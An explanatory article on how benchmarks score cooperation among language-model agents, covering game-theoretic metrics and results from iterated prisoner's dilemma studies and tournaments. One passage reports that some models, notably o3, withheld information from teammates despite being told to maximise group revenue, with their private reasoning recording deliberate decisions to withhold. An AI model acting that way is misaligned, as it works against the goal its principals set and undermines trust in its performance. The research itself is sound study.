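# How benchmarks measure cooperation between language-model agents

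## What it can mean to measure cooperation

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions on someone's behalf. These agents increasingly negotiate prices, share computing resources and divide up work with one another. Often each agent needs something from the others but is also trying to get a larger share for itself. Since about 2023, researchers have built benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score) to measure how well agents cooperate under these conditions. They usually put several agents in a game, record their actions and compute the score from that record.

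Researchers measure cooperation in different ways. Some count how often an agent makes the cooperative move. Others add up the agent's earnings or the group's, or check whether a shared resource lasted to the end of the game. Different agents can come first on two of these measures, even when both are calculated from the same games.

### Games with mixed motives

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how far the players' payoffs move together. Games of pure common interest, where whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, are at one end. Games of pure conflict, such as chess, are at the other end, where one player's gain is always the other's loss and cooperation is impossible. Everything in between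 is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two actions each, counting only differences in how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from the *CoopEval* benchmark (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

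| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

When a player cooperates, that player loses one point and the other gains two. Each player therefore scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect for this reason, they end with one point each, when they would have had two each if both had cooperated.

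Some researchers define "social dilemma" more broadly. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) write $R$ for the payoff from mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for the lone defector and $S$ for the lone cooperator. They require $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$. The last condition means that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. They also require at least one reason to defect, either greed ($T > R$) or fear ($P > S$). The prisoner's dilemma has both. The stag hunt, in which two hunters catch a stag only if neither runs off after a hare, has only fear, so a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect. It is a social dilemma under their definition but not under the stricter one, which requires that defecting always pays.

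### The main metrics

The simplest score is the cooperation rate, the share of an agent's moves that are the cooperative one:

$$p_C = \frac{\text{cooperative moves}}{\text{all moves}}$$

The rate of cooperative moves is the main metric in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), which tracks it round by round through repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Researchers can calculate this rate only if the game's moves are labelled as cooperating or defecting, and many games have no such labels. Leibo and colleagues studied a game in which two players gather apples and can fire a beam at each other. A player hit twice is out for a while. No single action in this game means "cooperate", so they counted how often each player fired the beam and set one threshold for calling a policy (a player's whole rule of behaviour) cooperative and another for calling it defecting. In their view,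 cooperativeness is a property of policies and comes in degrees, so any yes-or-no count in such a game depends on a cut-off the researcher chose.

Individual return is the total payoff that one agent collects for itself. If agent $i$ receives $r_{i,t}$ in round $t$ of a game with $T$ rounds, then

$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t}$$

Collective return combines the payoffs of all $N$ agents, by default as their sum. Two alternatives to the sum give more weight to agents with low payoffs. Egalitarian welfare is the payoff of the worst-off agent, and Nash welfare is the product of all the agents' payoffs.

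$$W_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \qquad W_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} (R_i - d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is what agent $i$ would get without any agreement. Suppose two players can agree on either 30 points for one and none for the other, or 14 points each, and would get nothing without an agreement. The sum favours the lopsided outcome, 30 to 28. Egalitarian welfare favours the even one, 14 to 0, and so does Nash welfare, 196 to 0. Researchers often take the $N$th root of the product to return it to the scale of a single player's payoff. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark built on a seven-player board game, takes the seventh root and sets every $d_i$ to zero. Nash welfare makes sense only when every gain is positive, because two losses multiply to a positive number. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore notes that one would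 first have to shift the payoffs to make them strictly positive. The size of that shift can affect how the outcomes rank.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' usual measure of inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{N \, W_{\text{sum}}} \sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$$

The sum adds up the gaps in earnings between agents, counting each pair once. An equality score of 1 means that everyone earned the same. The lowest possible score depends on the number of players. With two, it is 0.5, when one player has everything. The score does not measure how much the players earn in total, so two players who defect against each other for the whole game still score 1.

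Exploitability measures how much others can gain by deviating against an agent or a group. Let $\pi$ stand for the strategies that all the players are using, $\pi_{-i}$ for everyone's except player $i$'s, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff. The most that player $i$ could gain by switching to something else is

$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)$$

*OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, sums these gains over all players to get NashConv, and defines exploitability as half of NashConv for two-player games with a fixed total payoff. In these games, whatever the deviator gains the other player loses, so low exploitability guarantees that neither player can lose much if the other deviates. This guarantee doesn't hold in mixed-motive games, where a deviation can lower another player's payoff by far more than it raises the deviator's.

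### Ten rounds among three strategies

All of these numbers depend on which agents play together. An agent plays with copies of itself in self-play and with different agents in cross-play. Many benchmarks score one agent, called the focal agent, and treat the others, its co-players, as part of its environment.

Three simple strategies show how much these choices matter. Always-cooperate cooperates in every round, and always-defect defects in every round. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Each strategy plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma above against each of the three, including a copy of itself. The cells give the row strategy's points, then the other player's.

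| | vs always-cooperate | vs always-defect | vs tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 20, 20 | 0, 30 | 20, 20 |
| Always-defect | 30, 0 | 10, 10 | 12, 9 |
| Tit for tat | 20, 20 | 9, 12 | 20, 20 |

Tit for tat loses the first round to always-defect by 0 to 3. Both then defect in the next nine rounds, so the final score is 9 to 12. The scores below are each row's average over its three pairings.

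| | Cooperation rate | Own points | Joint points | Points of the worse-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 100% | 13.3 | 36.7 | 13.3 |
| Always-defect | 0% | 17.3 | 23.7 | 6.3 |
| Tit for tat | 70% | 16.3 | 33.7 | 16.3 |

Always-cooperate scores highest on cooperation rate, always-defect on individual return, and tit for tat on egalitarian welfare. Tit for tat would also score highest on the square root of Nash welfare with $d_i = 0$ (16.8, against 13.3 for always-cooperate and 6.8 for always-defect). All three strategies' strengths are reasonable to want in an agent. A person choosing an agent to act for them will care about its own points, while whoever runs the marketplace will care about everyone's; Dafoe and colleagues call these the individual perspective and the planner perspective. Even the planner has to choose between measures, because always-cooperate has the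 highest joint total, but that total includes a pairing in which always-defect earned all 30 points and always-cooperate earned none.

The ranking by own points also depends on which strategies are in the field. Always-defect earns 30 of its 52 points against always-cooperate, the only opponent that never retaliates. Without always-cooperate, tit for tat averages 14.5 points against 11 for always-defect, although neither has changed its behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues hold that in games like these one can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population of agents. They let that population change using replicator dynamics, a model of selection in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. The cooperation rate also depends on the opponents. Tit for tat cooperates in every round against two of its opponents and in one round out of ten against the third, so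 removing always-cooperate lowers its rate from 70% to 55%.

Self-play hides most of this. Two copies of always-cooperate and two copies of tit for tat leave identical records, with 20 points each and no defections, so a benchmark that used only self-play could not distinguish an agent that anyone can exploit from one that retaliates. Measuring exploitability does distinguish them. Against always-cooperate, a player who switches to constant defection gains 10 points over ten rounds, and the victim loses 20. Against tit for tat, the most a player can gain by deviating is 1 point, by defecting only in the last round. But two copies of always-defect have an exploitability of zero because there is nothing left to take from them, so a low exploitability score means little without some measure of welfare.

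### Precedents in reinforcement learning

Researchers met these problems before language models, in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built a game in which agents harvest apples. The apples regrow faster when more are left nearby, and never regrow once agents strip a patch bare. Agents can also fire a "time-out beam" that removes another agent for 25 steps. The researchers argue that no single number can adequately track a system with mixed incentives, and they report four measures. Efficiency is the group's total reward per time step. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which is later if the apples last. Peace is the average number of agents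 not in time-out.

The four measures did not move together during training. At first the agents wandered at random and apples stayed plentiful. After roughly 900 episodes they had learned to harvest so fast that the stock collapsed in every episode, and at the low point they collected less than half of what they had when acting randomly. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered, eventually slightly passing their original levels, while peace steadily declined because the agents had learned to shoot one another. With several agents in time-out at any moment, fewer were harvesting, and the apples had time to grow back. Someone who saw only efficiency and sustainability would have mistaken this for restraint. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) cites this paper as the reason for scoring language models on several measures at once.

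The other precedent went the opposite way and kept one number on top. Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, tests whether trained agents can cope with strangers. Each test mixes focal players, drawn from the population under evaluation, with background players whom they never met in training. The primary score is the average return of the focal players alone:

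$$\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, and $m$ is the number of focal players. In resident mode the focal players are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority. A third mode, universalization, fills every seat with copies of one policy, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that.

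One practical reason for preferring this score is that the suite runs from pure conflict to pure common interest. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) points out that the sum of all players' rewards is useless in zero-sum games, where it is always zero. Both papers suggest the background players' returns, and the inequality among them, as secondary measures for anyone considering deploying the agents. In the 2021 experiments, training on the group's reward often produced policies that coped less well with strangers than policies trained on individual reward.

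Focal return rewards cooperation only if the co-players' behavior makes cooperating score higher than defecting. In the example above, an always-defect agent visiting a group of always-cooperators would earn 30 points per pairing, an excellent score. In universalization mode, it would earn 10 and the other two strategies would each earn 20. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies focal scoring to language models on the condition that an agent can do well only through mutual gains.

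### Willingness, skill and outcome

A cooperation score may be evidence that an agent is willing to cooperate, that it is good at cooperating, or that its group ended up well off. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, separates capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) tests the same distinction by comparing what a model does when someone asks it directly under benign conditions with what it does when a user applies pressure. The outcome is a property of the whole group, and in the apple game it recovered without any agent becoming more willing to hold back.

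An agent can be too willing to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants researchers to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism, because few people would deploy an agent that always cooperates and lets anyone exploit it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes cooperativeness a two-sided scale for a similar reason. The negative end is refusing to share or coordinate when the task doesn't justify refusing, and the positive end is self-sacrifice.

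In most games, a low score could come from unwillingness to cooperate or from incompetence. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed an experiment to tell the two apart. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. Each agent has tasks that require pieces of information held by the others, and it can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. Sending carries no penalty, the sender keeps the piece, and the instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's revenue. The game is deliberately not a social dilemma, so agents have no selfish reason to withhold anything. The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software makes all the requests, output depends mainly on whether the agents answer them. When software answers all the requests, output depends on whether the agents ask for the right pieces and submit on time.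 The table shows five of the eight models tested, with output as a percentage of what perfect play achieves.

| Model | Requests answered | Output, normal play | Output, automated requests | Output, automated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108.1% | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| o3-mini | 94.6% | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77.0% | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |
| o3 | 60.1% | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
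| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |

A figure above 100% means that the agents also sent useful pieces unasked. GPT-4.1-mini answered far more of the requests it received than DeepSeek-R1 did, but its group produced about an eighth as much, so a score for helpfulness and a score for output would rank the two in opposite orders. OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of the problem the experiment was meant to expose. It produced little in normal play but came close to the maximum when software did the sending, so it evidently knew how to ask and submit. Yadav and colleagues conclude that it was withholding pieces, and they report that the private reasoning of the weaker performers contained explicit decisions to withhold.

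The figures for o3-mini fit that account less well. It answered nearly every request in normal play, yet its output fell by about two thirds when software took over making requests. The paper classes this as a failure to cooperate. But the software sent requests every round to every listed holder, which may have changed the task itself. If so, the condition measures something besides willingness to cooperate.

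Separating the two is harder in a real social dilemma, where refusing to cooperate can be the skilful choice. In a ten-round game against always-defect, tit for tat defects nine times, and without those defections it would score nothing. Conversely, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that an agent may cooperate in a test simply because it is not competent enough at pursuing its goal, and that such results could give false reassurance about how more capable agents will behave.

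Some evidence suggests that willingness and skill vary separately. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 classic games. The models had similar success at coordination games, scoring between 0.62 and 0.85 out of 1, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. General differences in playing strength therefore probably do not explain most of that spread. They may still explain part of it, since Affonso acknowledges that the design cannot rule out that the most cooperative models do not reason backward from the last round, where defection can no longer bring retaliation.

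## The iterated prisoner's dilemma: how often a model cooperates

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players play the prisoner's dilemma many times in a row and see each other's past moves. To test a language model, researchers send it a prompt before each round containing the payoffs, the moves so far and a request for its next move. The opponent may be a fixed strategy such as tit for tat, a program that moves at random, or another language model. Researchers usually score the model by its cooperation rate, which is how often it cooperates.

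### Random partners

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Meta's open models Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability $\alpha$, ranging from 0 (always defects) to 1 (always cooperates). At each value, every model played 100 games of 100 rounds, with instructions to collect as many points as possible in the long run.

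The researchers first checked whether the models understood the game. In every round of three trial games, they asked the models about the rules (such as the lowest payoff available), the history (such as what a player did in round 5) and the running totals. The models answered most kinds of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time. Llama 2 had trouble adding up points until the researchers put the totals into the prompt.

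The researchers also varied how much of the game's history the prompt contained. Against a partner that always defects, Llama 2 switched to defecting within about 5 to 10 rounds. With the full history in its prompt, it then drifted back and was cooperating fully after round 50. With only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The researchers used the ten-round window in all their experiments because defecting is the only sensible reply to this partner. That choice is reasonable, but this one scaffold setting moved Llama 2's late-game cooperation rate from one end of the scale to the other, and they picked the value that produced the behaviour they expected. The other two models played the same way with either amount of history.

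The three models responded differently to how often their partner cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with any partner that sometimes defected, and in nearly all rounds with one that never did. Llama 2's cooperation rate stayed near zero up to $\alpha = 0.4$ and then rose steeply. GPT-3.5's rate changed the least. It cooperated 20% to 40% of the time with partners that mostly defected, and did not always cooperate even with a partner that did.

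All three curves rise with $\alpha$, even though defecting earns more in every round at every value of $\alpha$, including 1, because a model's moves can't affect a random partner's next move. A model that identified the partner as random and maximized its own points would never cooperate, so its curve would be flat at zero. Fontana and colleagues call Llama 3 the most strategic of the three, yet it cooperated in nearly every round with the partner that always cooperated, when defecting would have earned more. The curves show how much each model's cooperation depends on how its partner treats it, which resembles reciprocity, but they can't show whether a model cooperates in order to get cooperation back.

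The paper's title refers to a comparison with people, for which the researchers used data from earlier experiments. They estimated which of several known strategies best explained each model's moves. With hostile partners, all three models resembled grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player first defects and then always defects. Once the partner cooperated more than about 60% of the time, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 resembled always-cooperate, while Llama 3 still resembled grim trigger. People mostly play always-defect in unfavourable conditions and a mixture of tit for tat and grim trigger in favourable ones, so the researchers concluded that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are more cooperative than people. The comparison is only a loose one, because "favourable" meant a longer game and a better payoff for cooperating in the human experiments, but a random partner that cooperated more often in the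 models' games.

### Points and forgiveness

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) scored models by the points they earned for themselves. GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 played ten-round games with one another. Each model's score was its points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had always chosen the moves that gave it the most points. In the prisoner's dilemma and closely related games, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.871, and Llama 2 lowest, at 0.731.

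One of their experiments shows what this score rewards. Each player got 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 0. GPT-4 played against a program that defects in round 1 and cooperates in the other nine. It cooperated in round 1 and then defected for the rest of the game. The table compares its result with those of two strategies that are more forgiving, calculated from the same payoffs.

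| Reply after round 1 | Own points | Partner's points | Joint points | Share of own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect for good (GPT-4) | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Retaliate once, then cooperate | 74 | 74 | 148 | 0.74 |
| Cooperate at once | 72 | 82 | 154 | 0.72 |

Of the three replies, GPT-4's has the highest individual return and the lowest collective return. Akata and colleagues note that constant defection is the equilibrium policy in a game of known length, meaning neither player could gain by departing from it alone, but that it reduces the joint payoff.

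GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds even when the researchers told it beforehand that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, so it had not simply failed to notice that the other player was cooperating again. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again, as people do when told the same thing.

The researchers also had 195 people play against GPT-4. Some faced the plain model, and others faced a version that had to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. The second version led to slightly more mutual cooperation, but the researchers detected no difference in the people's average points.

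### Fixed and shuffled partners

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) ran five small open models through 100 rounds and compared the results with human data from a 2022 study. To vary whether players could benefit from cooperating, they kept partners the same throughout in one condition and shuffled them in the other, where a player could not expect to reward or punish anyone later. The table shows results for the human players and three of the models.

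| Player | Cooperation, fixed partner | Cooperation, shuffled partners | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56.1% | 28.5% | −27.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% | −5 |
| Phi Mini | 28% | 50% | +22 |

Qwen had the highest cooperation rate in both conditions. It cooperated every time, even when the prompt told it that its partner would keep changing. People cooperated about half as often once they could no longer expect anything in return. The players chose between two colours, and blue meant cooperation, so a program that always printed "blue" would have earned the same score as Qwen. Qwen's perfect rate is therefore better evidence that it did not respond to the incentives than that it is skilled at cooperating.

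The experiment didn't test whether other players could exploit Qwen, because Qwen never faced a defection. Qwen always cooperated and finished both conditions with exactly 300 points. A player earned 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and nothing for cooperating with a defector, so Qwen could reach 300 only if its partner always cooperated too. A tit-for-tat player would have had the same record.

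Gao and Raffo also compare points, but for the human players this adds no information. Under their payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 and 0 otherwise), the two players together earn 2 points a round plus 2 more for every cooperative move. If a group cooperates at rate $p$ among its own members, its average over 100 rounds must be

$$100\,(1 + 2p)$$

For the two human rates, this gives 212.2 and 157 points, exactly the averages that Gao and Raffo report. The humans' lower earnings are therefore not a separate result from their lower cooperation rate.

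Each model played each condition only once, so part of Phi's jump could be due to chance. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports more success in matching human behaviour, finding that appropriately calibrated models reproduce aggregate human patterns. If the match depends on calibration, a human-like average reflects the set-up as well as the model.

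### Conditional cooperation

Gao and Raffo suggest measuring how likely a model is to cooperate after its partner has cooperated or defected. Fontana and colleagues had already computed several measures of this kind:

- Niceness is 1 if the player is not the first to defect in a game, and 0 otherwise.
- Forgiveness rises when the player cooperates again after a defection, and falls each time the partner returns to cooperating and the player keeps defecting.
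- Retaliation is the share of the partner's unprovoked defections that the player answers with an immediate defection.
- Troublemaking is the share of opportunities in which the player defects without provocation.

No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once against any partner. Tit for tat has all three traits, and Fontana and colleagues associate the combination with the most successful strategies. All three models scored fairly well on niceness, but that is easy against a random partner. A partner that cooperates half the time first defects in round 2 on average, and the model only has to keep cooperating until then to count as nice.

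Affonso uses two conditional rates, cooperation after the partner cooperated and cooperation after the partner defected.

| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest overall cooperation rate of the 25 models, but these figures show that it behaves much like tit for tat, so its overall rate depends heavily on its opponents. GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its partner does. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22.2%) than after its partner cooperated (14.3%), so a partner could exploit it by defecting more.

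Affonso sorts the models into strict reciprocators, grudge-holders, unconditional defectors and this one anti-reciprocator. The difference between the first two types is small, and Affonso applies it inconsistently. GPT-4.1 is classed as a strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Pro as a grudge-holder, although GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 1.5% of defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 2.8%.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports how often a model cooperates after each of the four combinations of both players' previous moves. These four rates distinguish tit for tat from grim trigger. After a round in which the player defected and its partner cooperated, tit for tat returns to cooperation and grim trigger keeps defecting. The table shows the rates for these two strategies and for three language models from one tournament.

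| Player | Both cooperated | It cooperated, partner defected | It defected, partner cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

In this tournament, GPT-4o mini cooperated 95.7% of the time overall and Claude 3 Haiku 95.8%. Yet Claude was twice as likely as GPT-4o mini to resume cooperating after defecting against a partner that had cooperated. When most rounds follow mutual cooperation, the overall rate mainly reflects how the models act in those rounds (the first column), where these two hardly differ.

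### Tournaments between models

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the iterated game famous around 1980 with computer tournaments, which tit for tat won. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments that included language models. Six of them began with 24 agents, made up of two copies each of ten hand-written strategies and two models. Every agent played every other. Both agents scored 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. After each round, the match had a fixed probability of ending, which the prompt stated.

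Once all the matches were over, the researchers changed the number of copies of each strategy according to its points, in a version of replicator dynamics. If a strategy had $N$ copies and averaged $F$ points per move, and $\bar{F}$ was the average over all strategies present, its new number of copies was

$$N' = N \left(\frac{F}{\bar{F}}\right)^2$$

before rounding to keep the population constant. Each tournament had five such phases.

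Game theory gives a benchmark for when cooperation should survive. Suppose the match continues with probability $\delta$ after each round and the partner plays grim trigger. The payoffs $R$, $P$ and $T$ from the definition of a social dilemma are 3, 1 and 5 here. Cooperating forever is worth $R/(1-\delta)$, while defecting now and forever is worth $T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good when

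$$\delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Cooperation can therefore sustain itself when the chance of the match ending is 10% or 25% per round, but not when it is 75%.

In each cell of the table, the first number is for Google's Gemini model and the second is for OpenAI's. The "basic" models are Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the "advanced" ones are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. In the run with mutation, the researchers kept putting an agent that chose its moves at random back into the population.

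| Models and chance of ending | Cooperation rate | Points per move | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 10% | 63.1%, 80.9% | 2.543, 2.669 | 2, 2 |
| Basic, 25% | 47.3%, 80.2% | 2.560, 2.565 | 2, 2 |
| Advanced, 10% | 85.2%, 87.6% | 2.793, 2.803 | 2, 3 |
| Advanced, 25% | 76.8%, 87.1% | 2.718, 2.657 | 2, 2 |
| Advanced, 75% | 2.2%, 95.7% | 2.207, 2.171 | 16, 0 |
| Advanced, 10%, with mutation | 84.4%, 87.3% | 2.825, 2.745 | 3, 2 |

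OpenAI's model had the higher cooperation rate in all six tournaments. Each company's model scored more points per move in three of them. Most of these gaps are small, and each tournament ran only once, so a difference of one copy means little.

The 75% tournament is the exception. Gemini almost stopped cooperating and took over two thirds of the population, while GPT-4o mini died out after two phases. Their average points hardly differ, but they cover different phases. GPT-4o mini played only while many partners still cooperated. Gemini's average also includes the last phases, when only Gemini and a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting survived, and they earned about one point a move from each other.

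GPT-4o mini's cooperation in this tournament seems to have been conditional, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as having collapsed into unconditional cooperation. Their figures show that it always opened by cooperating, but retaliated about five times in six after a partner exploited it. Matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so most moves were opening moves and it seldom had the chance to retaliate. Its cooperation rate could therefore have risen from 87.1% to 95.7% without any change in its strategy. Its mistake was to keep opening with cooperation when a second round was unlikely.

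The seventh tournament started with four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, an agent that moves randomly and a program that infers its opponent's strategy. Gemini and the inferring program finished with six copies each. Claude finished with five and GPT-4o mini with three, although these two models have almost identical cooperation rates.

*Skill Issue* (2026) uses the same payoffs over ten rounds but declares the player with more points the winner. Two players who cooperate throughout draw 30–30, while a player who defects only in the last round against a partner who cooperates wins 32–27. Tit for tat can never win under this rule because it never finishes a match ahead of its opponent. Since one player can win only if the other loses, the players no longer have the common interest that made it a mixed-motive game.

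### Game length, payoffs and wording

If both players know which round is the last, neither can punish a defection there, so both should defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then affect the last, so they should defect in that round too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Affonso's prompts state the number of rounds. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. A cooperation rate averaged over all ten rounds barely reflects this difference, because defecting in the last round can lower it by at most ten percentage points.

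Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself. Its last-round figure is consistent with that, but ordinary reciprocity would also explain it. Claude usually cooperates 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperates and 4.5% after its opponent defects, so it would cooperate 57% of the time in the last round if about six in ten opponents had cooperated in round 9. The human figure is not a close comparison, because the frontier models in this experiment played only against fixed strategies, few of which take the end of the game into account as people do.

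Models also differ in how they respond to an uncertain ending. In Akata and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 did not adjust its play to the probability that the game would continue. Gemini's cooperation rate in the tournaments fell from 85.2% to 76.8% and then to 2.2% as matches became shorter.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses this to test whether models respond to the size of the numbers, in English and Vietnamese. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that the size of the payoffs does affect cooperation.

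Researchers can also change the wording while keeping the payoffs fixed. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints two prompts with identical payoffs. One offers a choice between cooperating and defecting, and the other between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares wordings of this kind on both cooperation rate and average payoff. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that presenting a game as sharing between friends raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with presenting it as business. The estimate covers three models and four games, but it uses rates reconstructed from earlier publications, not new experiments. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* gives an example of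 how such a framing works. In a one-off game between friends, GPT-4 reasoned that it should cooperate because it would have no later chance to repair the friendship.

Akata and colleagues found much less sensitivity. They changed the order and names of the options, the payment units and the cover story, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version. That result covers only one model's reaction to one defection, so it does not show that cooperation rates in general are stable.

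The same model can cooperate at very different rates in different benchmarks. GPT-4o mini cooperated 50.3% of the time in Affonso's cooperation games and about 87% in Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% and 25% tournaments. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures are 28.5% and roughly 77% to 85%. The two experiments differ in the games, the opponents, the labels on the moves and whether the players know when the game will end, so the gap can't be attributed to one cause, and cooperation rates from different benchmarks should not be combined in one ranking.

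A model may also recognise the game and repeat what it has read about it, since the prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's tournaments are among the best-known examples in game theory. Many researchers therefore avoid the name and use neutral labels. Affonso uses pairs of letters, as do Akata and colleagues, and Gao and Raffo use colours. The payoffs are still recognisable, however. Fontana and colleagues ask comprehension questions, but these do not test whether a model recognises the game.

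Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models they tested were reasoning and not just remembering. Random endings and language-model opponents created situations absent from the older literature, and models presumably trained on the same literature played very differently. This is good evidence that the models were not replaying memorised matches, but weaker evidence that they were not borrowing a known strategy, since in at least one recorded explanation Gemini named tit for tat and cited its success as a reason to cooperate.

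### Reasons and messages

Even a full record of a model's moves doesn't show why it made them. A model may cooperate for nine rounds because it values cooperation, or because it plans to defect in the tenth. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore score what models write as well as what they do. Their benchmark has 24 mixed-motive games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and they tested 11 models and 50 people.

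Each player gets three scores. The behaviour score comes from fixed rules applied to moves and outcomes, and can include payoffs and retaliation as well as cooperation. For the reasoning score, a language model acting as judge grades the player's explanation for each move on criteria such as the player's motives, its model of the opponent and how far ahead it thinks. The communication score comes from a judge's labels for the players' messages to one another. These are some results for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, out of 100.

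| Player | Behaviour | Reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96 | 93 | 88 |
| GPT-5 pro | 94 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 91 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 92 | 97 | 72 |
| Humans | 86 | 82 | 89 |

A different model comes first in each column. DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale has the highest reasoning score of the twelve players and the lowest communication score. Xie and colleagues find the same pattern in other models built for long reasoning and call it "overthink-undercommunicate". People ranked ninth on behaviour and second on communication.

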